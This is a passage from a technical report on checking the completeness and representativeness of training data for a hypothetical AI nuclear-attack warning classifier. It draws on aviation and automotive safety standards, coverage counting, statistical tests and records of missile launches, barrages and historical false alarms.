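| B1: The dataset includes every recorded set of ten or more launches within an hour, with the evidence for its label | An outside analyst compares the dataset with a separate radar log | Yes, with access to the archives |
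| B2: The dataset includes 100 simulated attacks for each combination of four attack sizes, three levels of jamming and three states of the sensor network | Count the attacks in each of the 36 combinations | Yes, with 3,600 simulated attacks |
| B3: The timing and mix of missiles in the simulated attacks match those of real attacks to within 10% | Compare the simulated attacks with recorded ones | No, because no recorded attack exists |

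B2 resembles the synthetic rain in Hawkins's example. But people can judge synthetic rain because they have seen real rain, and Hawkins's team sampled the generated images to check that they were relevant and accurate. B3 fails because no real attack has been recorded, so nobody could check the order and timing of simulated launches in this way.

The team should keep B3 rather than delete or reword it, record it as failed, and report the failure to whoever is responsible for the whole warning system. According to Hawkins, developers must tell the people developing the larger system about any case where the AI does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of its inputs. A reworded B3 that required three experts to judge the simulated attacks realistic could pass, but it would measure whether the experts agreed with the simulator. The team could verify the dataset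 against B1 and B2 but could not validate it for attacks.

### Tracing a missing mass launch to its consequence

Abbaspour and colleagues describe four methods for analysing the safety of datasets. In a hazard and operability study, reviewers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data. Fault tree analysis traces a harmful event back to its causes. Failure mode and effects analysis lists what could go wrong and the effects of each failure. System-theoretic process analysis is used to find unsafe interactions between parts, which can occur even when each part works properly.

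Take one gap in the warning classifier's data. No sensor has recorded a mass launch, meaning hundreds of long-range missiles fired within a few minutes. The guideword "no" finds this gap immediately, but tracing it forwards takes more thought. One possible path (again invented) runs as follows:

1. An enemy fires 300 missiles from silos a few kilometres apart. The software that processes the infrared images merges neighbouring exhausts and drops others when it runs out of capacity. Hawkins mentions a similar limit in cars, where the object database is finite and has to merge or discard objects.
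2. The classifier receives 90 events instead of 300, many with strange brightness and motion.
3. Every simulated attack in its training set had clean, separate exhausts. The strange-looking events in the set were real recordings of sensor faults, with the label "no attack". The classifier gives the attack a score of 0.2.
4. The crew, with about three minutes to decide, sees a low score next to a screen full of launches. Some of them trust the score, and others spend a minute trying to explain it.
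5. The warning reaches the country's leaders late or not at all.

The same gap could also cause a false alarm. If every training example with hundreds of events is a simulated attack, the model may learn that hundreds of events always mean an attack. A computer fault that produced hundreds of phantom launches would then get a high score.

Engineers can address both paths. They could overlay several hundred recordings of single launches, run the result through the sensor software and find how many launches it takes before the software starts to merge exhausts. This would test the first two steps mostly with real data. They could add simulated sensor faults with hundreds of events and label them "no attack", so that the number of events alone doesn't decide the score. They could also show the crew the launch count separately from the score. But none of this would reveal what pattern of launches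 an enemy would choose, so the team would still have to report that part of the gap.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with systems that behave dangerously even though every part works as designed. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software faults. In an example from ISO (2022), an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The system's poor recognition is a "functional insufficiency", and the circumstance that exposes it is a "triggering condition". The Soviet false alarm of 1983 fits this pattern, with sunlight on clouds as the triggering condition.

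Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four groups into which developers sort driving scenarios:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

A scenario is "hazardous" here if it makes the system behave dangerously. A child running into the road is not a hazardous scenario if the car reliably brakes in time. Developers try to discover Area 3 scenarios, which moves them to Area 2, and then to change the system so that these scenarios move to Area 1. For the Soviet system, sunlight on clouds moved from Area 3 to Area 2 in September 1983.

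Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area shows how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they carry. A team could remove thousands of minor scenarios from Area 3 and still leave most of the risk if a missed attack remained there.

A nuclear attack is hard to place in the table because the developers know that it could happen but don't know whether the classifier would miss it. ISO calls a condition a "potential triggering condition" when nobody has yet established that it causes dangerous behaviour. For cars, a test usually shows whether it does, but testing the classifier on simulated attacks could not rule out that it would miss a real one. There may also be kinds of attack that no planner has thought of, and these belong in Area 3 if the classifier would miss them.

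Carmakers search Area 3 largely by driving, though simulation can help. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates scenarios and flags those in which a simulated vehicle breaks its safety limits. Engineers could use the same method to search for attacks that fool the warning classifier. They might well find real weaknesses, but only in attacks that the simulator can produce. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, assessed ten ways of reducing road testing and found that none could fully replace it.

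### Learning from service

Carmakers go on learning after they release a system. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 requires them to define, before release, a process for monitoring the system in the field. ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting field data and then retraining, revalidating and reapproving the model. Abbaspour and colleagues call the resulting loop a "data flywheel", in which engineers find the model's mistakes in service, correct the labels, retrain the model and send out the new version. Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving for this purpose by early 2026.

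Waymo's robotaxis show the value and limits of this loop. US regulators opened an inquiry in October 2025 after one of them failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall in December and said it believed recent software fixes were sufficient. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. It is also investigating further school-bus incidents in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, so the fixes may not have been enough. Both the problem and its possible return came to light because robotaxis meet school buses all the time.

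Nuclear warning systems also run every day, and the carmakers' method works for Question A. Engineers can use radar tracks and announcements to find missed launches and false reports, then label these errors and retrain the model.

For Question B, service reveals only one kind of error. The reason is clear from a formula that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 21448, here rewritten for attacks:

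rate of missed attacks = probability of a miss when an attack happens × rate of attacks

A car can brake for no reason on an empty road, but it can miss an obstacle only when there is one. Roads have plenty of obstacles, so a carmaker can measure how often its cars meet one and how often they miss it. A warning system can raise a false alarm on any day without an attack, and its crew will know within about half an hour that no missiles have landed. Service without an attack therefore provides data on false alarms, but none on how likely the classifier is to miss an attack.

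Retraining on this one-sided record could make the classifier worse. Each false alarm adds an example labelled "no attack", but no examples labelled "attack" come from service, so each update would train the classifier only to score events lower. The false alarm rate might fall each time, and the engineers could take this as progress while the classifier became more likely to miss an attack. They should therefore rerun all the simulated attacks after every update and investigate any drop in the scores.

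A nuclear attack warning system also faces an opponent. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard, and mostly deals with conditions such as weather, road layout and careless drivers, which are not chosen to exploit weaknesses in a car's training data. A government planning a nuclear attack would have every reason to look for conditions that the warning system handles badly, and it could avoid showing them in peacetime. Area 3 for Question B may therefore include attacks designed to go unrecognised, which more years of peacetime service would not reveal.

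## Measuring completeness and representativeness

Under both the aviation and automotive rules, the team has a list of data requirements to check. Checking completeness is mostly counting, and the team can do it even for attacks if it can list the possible attacks. Checking representativeness also requires knowing the distribution of inputs in real use. The team can estimate that distribution for launch detection from years of sensor records, but even better statistical methods won't let it do so for attacks, because no real attack has been recorded.

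### Counting the data in each cell

To apply EASA's box-counting check to the warning classifier, the team might use six operating parameters (the values are invented, and jamming is now one of the sensor states):

| Operating parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Launch region | Five land regions, three sea areas | 8 |
| Missile class | Short-range, medium-range, intermediate-range, hypersonic glide, land-based intercontinental, submarine-launched intercontinental | 6 |
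| Salvo size | 1, 2 to 10, 11 to 30, 31 to 100, 101 to 1,000 | 5 |
| Trajectory type | Standard, lofted (high), depressed (low), manoeuvring | 4 |
| Background | Night, clear day, sunlit cloud, aurora | 4 |
| Sensor state | All working, some lost, jammed | 3 |

Each box, or cell, takes one value from each row, so there are 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 11,520 cells. Suppose the dataset has examples in every cell except those that combine one of the two intercontinental classes with one of the two largest salvo sizes. That leaves 2 × 2 × (8 × 4 × 4 × 3) = 1,536 cells empty, or 13% of the total, and every mass intercontinental attack falls in one of them.

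A team that checked one parameter at a time would miss the lack of large salvos of intercontinental missiles. The dataset has small salvos of intercontinental missiles and salvos of hundreds of shorter-range missiles, so every value in the table has examples.

In practice the number of cells grows very fast. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to keep it manageable:

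1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only shows up in data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small differences affect safety more.
5. Count the data in each combination of bins, list the empty ones, create scenarios to fill them, and count again.

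They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The full domain had 55,296,000 cells. They cut it to 192,000 by using a single bin each for the previous advice and the vertical speed of the other aircraft, which flew level in all their simulations.

They then used physics to remove more. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and a near-collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left before the closest approach, the largest height difference that can still end in a near-collision is therefore

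h_max(τ) = 100 + (3,200 / 60) × τ feet, up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet.

Ten seconds before the closest approach, this limit is about 633 feet, and the team can ignore anything above it. After they also dropped cases in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, 76,416 cells remained. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data fell into only 2,001 of these cells (2.62%). Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so a low figure was likely, but it shows that a large dataset can still be far from complete.

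Removing impossible cells would work for the warning classifier too. A missile in a land silo can't come from a sea area, which rules out 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 720 cells, though the counts below keep all 11,520 cells for simplicity. But two of the other shortcuts would be dangerous. Stefani and colleagues allow a team to drop very unlikely combinations if the certifying authority agrees, and a mass nuclear attack would be among the first dropped. They also gave the other aircraft's vertical speed a single bin because it never varied in their data. If the warning team gave salvo size a single bin because its archive held only single launches, its coverage score would rise and mass attacks would disappear from the list of empty cells.

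The method also works only for parameters that are numeric or have a meaningful order. The team could replace missile class with range in kilometres or engine burn time. Launch regions have no natural order, so experts would have to decide where one region ends and the next begins.

Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single data point. This shows that someone tested the region, but not that the model works there. A stricter minimum of 100 examples per cell, like the one in the invented data requirements, would require 1,152,000 examples here.

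Cell counting also depends on having the right parameters, because it measures completeness only for the parameters that someone has listed. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD only because its description lacks a parameter. The table above has no parameter for the distance between launchers. A simulated attack from widely spaced silos would therefore fill the same cell as a real attack from silos a few kilometres apart, even though the sensor software might merge the exhausts only in the real attack.

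### Checking every pair of values

A less demanding check is to list every pair of values from two different parameters, such as "land-based intercontinental" with "101 to 1,000", and see whether each pair occurs in the data. Six parameters form 15 pairs of parameters. Launch region and missile class give 8 × 6 = 48 pairs of values, launch region and salvo size give 8 × 5 = 40, and all 15 parameter pairs together give 367.

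In the example dataset only four pairs are missing, because two missile classes never occur with two salvo sizes. The share of pairs covered is therefore 363 / 367, or 99%. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this kind of coverage separately for each combination of parameters. A presentation, *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, adds two useful measures, which are the share of combinations with full coverage and the lowest coverage of any combination:

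| Measure | Example dataset |
|---|---|
| Cells with data | 9,984 of 11,520 (87%) |
| Value pairs covered | 363 of 367 (99%) |
| Parameter pairs with full coverage | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Lowest coverage of any parameter pair | 26 of 30 (87%) |

The 99% is an average over 15 parameter pairs, and the whole gap is in one pair. A manager who saw only the average would probably approve the dataset, even though it contains no mass intercontinental attack.

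EASA's guidance sets a stricter standard than a high average. An applicant should evaluate a trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" before calling its testing complete. The guidance doesn't define the phrase further, but it most naturally means that every pair of values needs test data. If so, the dataset fails, because four pairs are missing. The team should report each one by name, as in "land-based intercontinental, 101 to 1,000 missiles: no examples", so that readers can see exactly what the dataset lacks.

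A dataset can pass the pair check and still have large gaps. Covering all 367 pairs takes at least 48 examples, because each example can match only one launch region with one missile class. A well-designed set of 64 would be enough, but it would leave more than 99% of the cells empty. The check also does not detect missing combinations of three values. Submarine missiles on depressed trajectories in a large salvo would give very little warning, but a dataset could cover all three pairs in that description without containing the full combination. The example has 2,346 sets of three values, which is still few enough for a computer to check.

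The warning team can also use the same lists to compare datasets. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues define a coverage measure for the differences between two datasets and use it to help predict how well a model will perform. The team could list the pairs that occur in the test set but not in the training set, and examine the classifier's errors on those first.

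### Looking for gaps with principal components

Cell counting needs parameters with names. An infrared recording also has features that nobody put in the ODD, such as how its brightness flickers. Principal component analysis helps a team look at many features at once:

1. For each feature, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, so that metres and seconds become comparable.
2. Find the direction in which the data spread out most. This is the first principal component, a weighted sum of the features.
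3. Find the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first.
4. Plot every data point by its position along these two directions.

EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly. A dense cluster may mean the dataset has too many similar examples, and an empty patch may mean something is missing. EASA recommends two or three components because people can't read a plot with more.

The directions come from the data, which is a serious limitation here. If every recording contains one launch, the number of launches doesn't vary and contributes nothing to either direction, so the plot might look evenly filled even though the dataset has no salvos. The team can avoid this by analysing recordings and simulated attacks together and plotting them in different colours. If the recordings then sit in one corner, the rest of the plot shows where the dataset depends entirely on simulation. The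 team should also check how much of the total spread the two directions account for. If it is only 30%, large gaps may not appear in the plot.

### Comparing the data with a target distribution

To assess representativeness, the team first writes down a target distribution, the share of inputs it expects in each condition during real use. The team then measures how far the dataset departs from this target. For low-dimensional parameters, EASA names several standard tests, including chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov.

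The chi-square test works on categories. Suppose that satellite records show how often each background occurs, and the team has 1,000 recorded launches for Question A (invented numbers):

| Background | Target share | Expected launches | Launches in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 40% | 400 | 430 |
| Clear day | 30% | 300 | 290 |
| Sunlit cloud | 20% | 200 | 190 |
| Aurora | 10% | 100 | 90 |

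For each row, take the difference between the last two columns, square it and divide by the expected number. Then add up the results:

χ² = 30²/400 + 10²/300 + 10²/200 + 10²/100 = 4.08

With four categories, a dataset drawn from the target distribution would score above 7.81 only 5% of the time. A score of 4.08 is below that threshold, so the test does not reject the dataset. The threshold becomes unreliable if any category has an expected count below about five.

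The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is for continuous parameters such as the angle of the sun. For each angle x, it compares the share of the dataset at or below x with the share expected under the target distribution. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two. For large samples, the 5% threshold for D is about 1.36 / √n, where n is the number of data points. With 1,000 launches the threshold is 0.043, so a D of 0.03 would pass. The team has to set the target distribution beforehand, because fitting it to the same data makes the test too easy to pass.

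Both tests depend heavily on dataset size. If the team had 100,000 launches with the same shares as in the table, χ² would be 408 and the dataset would fail badly, although it would be just as close to the target as before. Conversely, a dataset of 100 launches divided 50, 28, 14 and 8 passes with a χ² of 4.83, even though it has far too few launches over sunlit cloud, the background involved in the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

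Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran into the first problem. They tested 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters, and chi-square rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly. They replaced it with two measures that don't grow with the size of the dataset. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), which comes to 0.06 for the table above whether there are 1,000 launches or 100,000. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the target share P with the dataset's share Q in each category:

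D_KL = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

It is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.002 for the table. The paper suggests calling a parameter "excellent" if V is below 0.10 and D_KL is below 0.05, and a failure if V reaches 0.40 or D_KL reaches 0.50. It presents these thresholds as engineering guidance, since regulators have set no limits.

Four of the eight parameters were excellent on both measures. For the height difference between the aircraft, the data spanned 93% of the allowed range and reached 90% of the bins, but most points lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much wider. D_KL was 1.04, a clear failure, but V was 0.17, which counts as "good". The two measures disagree partly because D_KL rises sharply when bins that should have data are empty.

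When a bin is empty, Q is 0 and the formula has no finite value, so Stefani and colleagues treat the bin as if it had a share of one in a million. This number is arbitrary, and changing it can change the result. Suppose the target puts 10% of cases in a bin that is empty in the dataset, and everything else matches. With a floor of one in a million, D_KL is about 1.06 and the parameter fails. With a floor of one in a thousand, it is about 0.37, which is only "poor" on their scale. To avoid relying on an arbitrary floor, they first require at least one data point in every bin, and a warning dataset without attacks would fail that requirement.

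All of these measures assume independent data points. Ninety seconds of images from one launch are not ninety independent examples, so the team should count launches rather than images. Stefani and colleagues also apply these measures to one parameter at a time and use their cell-counting method to check combinations. A dataset could match the target for missile class and for salvo size separately and still contain no salvo of intercontinental missiles.

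### Telling in-domain from out-of-domain data

Simple tests don't work well on images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA describes a more general tool, a discriminator, which takes in a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. Engineers check that the discriminator gives a high probability to data they know to be in-domain and a low one to data they know to be out-of-domain. None of this data needs labels such as "launch" or "not a launch", which makes it easier to collect.

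Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, built a related tool that scores single inputs. Each recorded point gives a new input x a score between 0 and 1, which falls as x gets further away. The tool combines the scores αᵢ from all recorded points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If an input scores 0.5 against one recording, 0.4 against another and 0 against the rest, its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The input counts as in-domain if this score is above a threshold. The team sets the threshold using held-back recordings, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, is wrongly counted as out-of-domain.

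They tested the tool on two collision-avoidance systems with a known domain. More than 99% of the test inputs it classified as inside the domain were inside it. But with the 10% threshold, it correctly classified only 59% of the in-domain inputs for one system and 46% for the other, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. They acknowledge that the method leaves out valid conditions that are absent from the data.

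A tool of this kind, built from real warning data, would probably classify a mass attack as out-of-domain. But it would give the same result for hundreds of phantom launches caused by a computer fault, so the crew would still have to work out whether the attack was real. If the engineers added simulated attacks to the recorded data, a real attack that resembled them would count as in-domain, but the tool couldn't show whether the simulations were realistic.

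### What EASA's research project concluded

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which of these methods work in practice. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. Their *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024) draws on more than 80 references and tests methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

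The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and found no method that could isolate even some of them. Almost no tools exist specifically for measuring the two properties, so engineers must adapt general ones, such as measures of entropy or of similarity between samples. The consortium concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy" in the information they provide and need rigorous expert analysis, and that none is good enough to use alone. Methods for classification systems are more developed than those for tasks such as transcription, which is a slight advantage for a warning classifier.

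This reliance on experts is a bigger problem for Question B than for aviation, because nobody can compare an empty patch in a plot with real attacks. Several experts might agree about such a patch only because they learned from the same doctrine and war plans.

The MLEAP consortium describes a trade-off between completeness and representativeness. Engineers have to add extra examples of rare cases or the model won't learn them, but this makes the dataset less representative. In the consortium's tests on drone collision avoidance, two ways of dealing with unbalanced data did not clearly improve performance on unseen cases. So a team that adds many simulated attacks can't assume that the classifier will handle real ones better. The consortium also writes that measuring either property objectively requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the system will observe.

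### No target distribution for attacks

Stefani and colleagues rank the sources engineers should use for a target distribution. Real data comes first, followed by data from a reference simulation, then an assumption based on physics, and then expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none of these is available, engineers mark the parameter "undefined" and investigate further.

For Question B, the first source has no data. A simulator can generate thousands of attacks, but its users' settings determine the share of each kind. Physics limits which attacks an enemy can launch, but not which of those it would choose. Experts can estimate these shares from arsenals, exercises and published doctrine, and the team could sensibly use the estimates to decide which attacks to simulate first. But using them as the target distribution would make the test nearly circular, because the same experts would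 probably have written the simulated attacks.

The choice of target matters a great deal. The collision-avoidance study had no operational data, so it set its targets from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. It suggests that the failure on height difference is partly due to a target that was too broad, since real encounters happen mostly at small height differences. Air traffic surveillance data could settle that question, but no equivalent data exist for nuclear attacks.

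Even a record of past attacks wouldn't settle the distribution, because an enemy may choose its attack to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The overall missed-attack rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the enemy:

missed-attack rate = Σ (share of attacks in a cell × miss rate in that cell)

Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and the classifier misses 1% of nine kinds and 60% of the tenth. If all ten are equally likely, it misses 6.9% of attacks. If the enemy knows about the weakness and uses only the tenth kind, the classifier misses 60%. The enemy also partly controls the background, since it can attack in a season and at an hour when sunlight on clouds interferes with the sensors.

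An enemy won't necessarily choose an attack that the classifier is likely to miss. It may not know where the classifier is weak, and it has other aims, such as hitting its targets and keeping its preparations secret. Its arsenal also limits its options. These considerations make some attacks less likely, but they don't provide a probability for any of them.

### Covering the possible range evenly

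The best reply is to stop trying to match the distribution of real attacks and cover the physically possible range evenly instead. The team divides that range into cells, simulates the same number of attacks in each, and claims only that the dataset is complete. It removes a cell only when physics or the known arsenals rule it out, never because it seems unlikely. It then reports the miss rate for each cell, worst first. The worst result is more relevant than the average anyway, because an enemy might find the weakest cell.

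This approach is honest and feasible, and it would fill the example's 1,536 empty cells, though only with simulated data. But it also loses several things.

The team couldn't estimate how many real attacks the classifier would miss. It could average the miss rates over all cells, but that average would apply only to an enemy who chose a cell at random. The team also couldn't offer what EASA calls a generalisation bound, a guarantee that limits how much worse a model may perform in service than in development. EASA treats representativeness as a prerequisite for these bounds because the calculation assumes that the development data come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

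Spreading the simulated attacks evenly isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how the team divides salvo sizes into bins. With the five bins in the table, a fifth of the attacks involve 101 to 1,000 missiles. If the team instead gave every number from 1 to 1,000 an equal share, that group would make up 90% of them. A classifier trained on the second dataset would get very few examples of small attacks and might learn to ignore them. The team has to choose the bins by judgement, so the dataset still depends partly on guesses about which attacks are likely.

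Treating all cells equally can also direct work towards conditions that will hardly ever occur, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest filtering out the least likely conditions, but a warning team can't do that safely without knowing how often each would occur in real attacks. The team would therefore have to put as much work into a salvo of medium-range missiles under an aurora as into a mass launch from known silo fields.

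A team that uses this approach should still record representativeness for Question B as not shown, even if every cell is full and all 367 pairs are covered.

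## Listing the real recordings and what they leave out

Before a team can count the examples in each cell, it has to find out which recordings exist. Question A has recordings to draw on, because US sensors picked up more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025 alone. There are no recordings of a nuclear attack, but a few of the launch recordings look enough like one to be valuable "no" examples for Question B.

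| Recordings | What they supply to Question A | What they supply to Question B | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine detections by US sensors | Launches of many types, plus fires and explosions as "no" examples | Ordinary days without an attack | Large salvos, apart from the barrages below |
| Space launches | Rockets that look like missiles | Harmless launches of large rockets | Variety, because a few rocket types dominate |
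| Intercontinental and submarine missile tests | The missile types an attacker would use | The same missiles in flight with no attack under way | More than 16 launches at once |
| Iranian barrages, 2024 to 2026 | Many launches close together | Large attacks that were not nuclear | Intercontinental missiles |
| Russian missiles fired at Ukraine | Wartime launches, mostly short-range | A nuclear-capable missile without a nuclear warhead | Intercontinental missiles |
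| False alarms of 1980, 1983 and 1995 | Sunlit cloud and a research rocket | Events that alarmed real crews | Numbers, and access to Russian data |
| Nuclear test explosions | Nothing | The flash of a nuclear weapon, after it goes off | Recordings from the detectors now in orbit |

### Launches seen by US sensors

In the latest official count, General Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told the Senate that the command's sensors had detected and tracked over 6,000 missile launches worldwide in 2025 (*Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, 2026). The Space-Based Infrared System detected nearly a thousand launches in 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *Liftoff to orbit in under an hour* (2021).

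These two figures don't prove a sixfold rise, because the first covers all of the command's sensors, including radars, and the second covers one satellite system. Neither is broken down by missile type. Iran's missiles in June 2025 make up less than a tenth of the 6,000. Many of the others were probably short-range missiles fired in the war in Ukraine, but the total might also include interceptors or large artillery rockets. A team would need to know the mix, because a classifier trained mostly on artillery rockets could score high on Question A despite having been trained on few of the missiles that matter.

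"No" examples are plentiful too. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* reports that the satellites provide data on thousands of non-missile events a year, such as explosions, fires and plane crashes. It also mentions a catalogue of infrared and electromagnetic signatures of missiles and aircraft, kept by a US intelligence centre. Grim's *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* quotes a general who, in July 2025, reported thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. That ratio is far below the 1,200 false alarms per real event in the Space Force's 2023 account of its false-track project, so the two offices must be counting different things. A team that receives either dataset should first ask what counts as an event.

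### Space launches and missile tests

Governments and companies attempted about 260 orbital launches in 2024 and more than 300 in 2025. These are easy to label because operators announce most launches in advance and often broadcast them. But about half were SpaceX Falcon rockets from a few pads in Florida and California, so the launches are much less varied than one would expect from a set of 300.

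Intercontinental missiles fly far less often. The US Air Force usually fires a few unarmed Minuteman III missiles a year from California and has run more than 300 such tests in all. The US Navy's Trident II submarine missile has made nearly 200 successful flights since 1987. In September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time in more than forty years, though it also tests missiles over its own territory. The world total is probably a few dozen a year at most. A 1988 agreement commits the United States and Russia to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching such a missile, so their launches are also easy to label.

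Nearly all of these tests involve one missile or a handful. In the largest known salvo, in August 1991, the Soviet submarine Novomoskovsk fired all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes. American satellites presumably detected it, but with sensors that are now out of service. The missiles also came from one point in the sea, whereas an attack from silos would come from many points on land.

Some missile types have only one or two recorded flights. Whiting (2025) reports in *Fiscal Year 2026 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* that in 2021 China sent a glide vehicle 25,000 miles through space before it re-entered the atmosphere and manoeuvred towards a target in China. A weapon like this can approach from any direction and avoid the early-warning radars. China's foreign ministry, however, described the launch as a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. If the American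 account is correct, a labelling rule that relied on public announcements would misclassify the launch.

### Missile barrages in recent wars

Iran has supplied most of the large salvos on record. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, publishes a list compiled from open sources. FDD's Long War Journal, in *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026), counts at least 15 operations since January 2024, of which the later ones were:

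| Dates | Ballistic missiles | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 April 2024 | About 120 | Israel |
| 1 October 2024 | 180 to 200 | Israel |
| 13–24 June 2025 | 550 to 570 | Israel, a US base in Qatar |
| 28 February–8 April 2026 | More than 1,400 | Israel, US bases, Gulf states and others |
| 8 April–27 June 2026 | About 120, in nine smaller attacks | Gulf states, Israel, US facilities in Jordan |

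FDD (2026) puts the total for the four large waves at 2,200 to 2,400. Official accounts mostly agree. One exception is *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force article (Ayre, 2026), which gives more than 150 missiles for April 2024 rather than 120. The higher figure probably includes cruise missiles, since *First Warning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 120 ballistic missiles, about 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. A dataset built from both sources would list the same night twice with different totals unless its builders had decided whether to count cruise missiles as launches.

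A barrage of 200 missiles also doesn't put 200 exhausts in front of a sensor at once. Suppose that Iran fires 200 missiles evenly over 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) and each engine burns for 90 seconds. The average number burning at any moment is

200 × 90 / 1,800 = 10

Suppose an enemy fires 300 intercontinental missiles over five minutes, one per second, and each burns for 180 seconds. At the peak, 180 are burning at once. Real barrages come in bursts, so the first figure would sometimes be well above 10, but the gap is still very large. If the team files the October 2024 barrage under "101 to 1,000 missiles", its coverage table will overstate the coverage. It would be better to add an operating parameter for the number of engines burning at once.

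The record of April 2024 may also be incomplete. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Even Better'*, the operations centre that passes warnings to troops found that "data is a choke point" during a barrage. It removed some of the choke points before October so that its people and data systems could record far more events. If the systems did drop events in April, they probably did so in the busiest minutes, which a team would most want.

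The 2026 war should be the richest source. JINSA's *Iran’s missile firepower has almost run out* reports that Iran began firing barrages on the opening day, sooner and in far greater numbers than in June 2025, and that its fire then declined rapidly. Iran fired an average of about 35 missiles a day over the 40 days, so the opening days must have been much heavier. The team should ask for recordings of those days first.

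How useful a barrage is for Question B depends on whose warning system is being trained. For an American classifier, a barrage aimed at Israel is an easy "no", because the projected impact points are nowhere near the United States. For an Israeli classifier, it is about as hard as a "no" can be, because hundreds of missiles are heading for the country and only their warheads, which the sensors can't identify, distinguish the barrage from a nuclear attack. Israel's leaders could rely on the intelligence judgement that Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the classifier doesn't receive that judgement as an input. A model trained to score these barrages near 0 might learn that large salvos aimed at Israel are not nuclear.

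Russia has fired ballistic missiles at Ukraine since February 2022, usually a few at a time and occasionally a few dozen in a night. The Ukrainian air force publishes counts, which would help with labeling. Any test set should include Russia's November 2024 launch of an Oreshnik at the city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, but this one carried non-nuclear warheads. Russia had notified the United States shortly beforehand through a channel meant to reduce nuclear risk, but a classifier given only infrared and radar data would not have received that message.

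### Three false alarms

The 1980, 1983 and 1995 alarms are the best-known "no" examples. For each, a team needs to know what exposed the error and whether that information would have reached the classifier. (An alarm in 1979 came from training data, which raises different problems.)

Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent chip in a communications computer was replacing 0s with 2s in the missile count in each message. Officers found the error by checking with the warning centre, which had no sign of an attack, and by noticing that displays in different command posts disagreed.

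If the classifier took its data directly from the sensors, it would have had the decisive information, because it would have received no events. If it took its data from the faulty computer's output, it might have received a missile count with no supporting tracks. Either way, the incident left no sensor recording to learn from, but it is a good reason to add corrupted messages to the test set.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 did start with a sensor. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up, and the system reported five launches. Stanislav Petrov doubted the report, and ground radars later confirmed that it was false when they detected no missiles.

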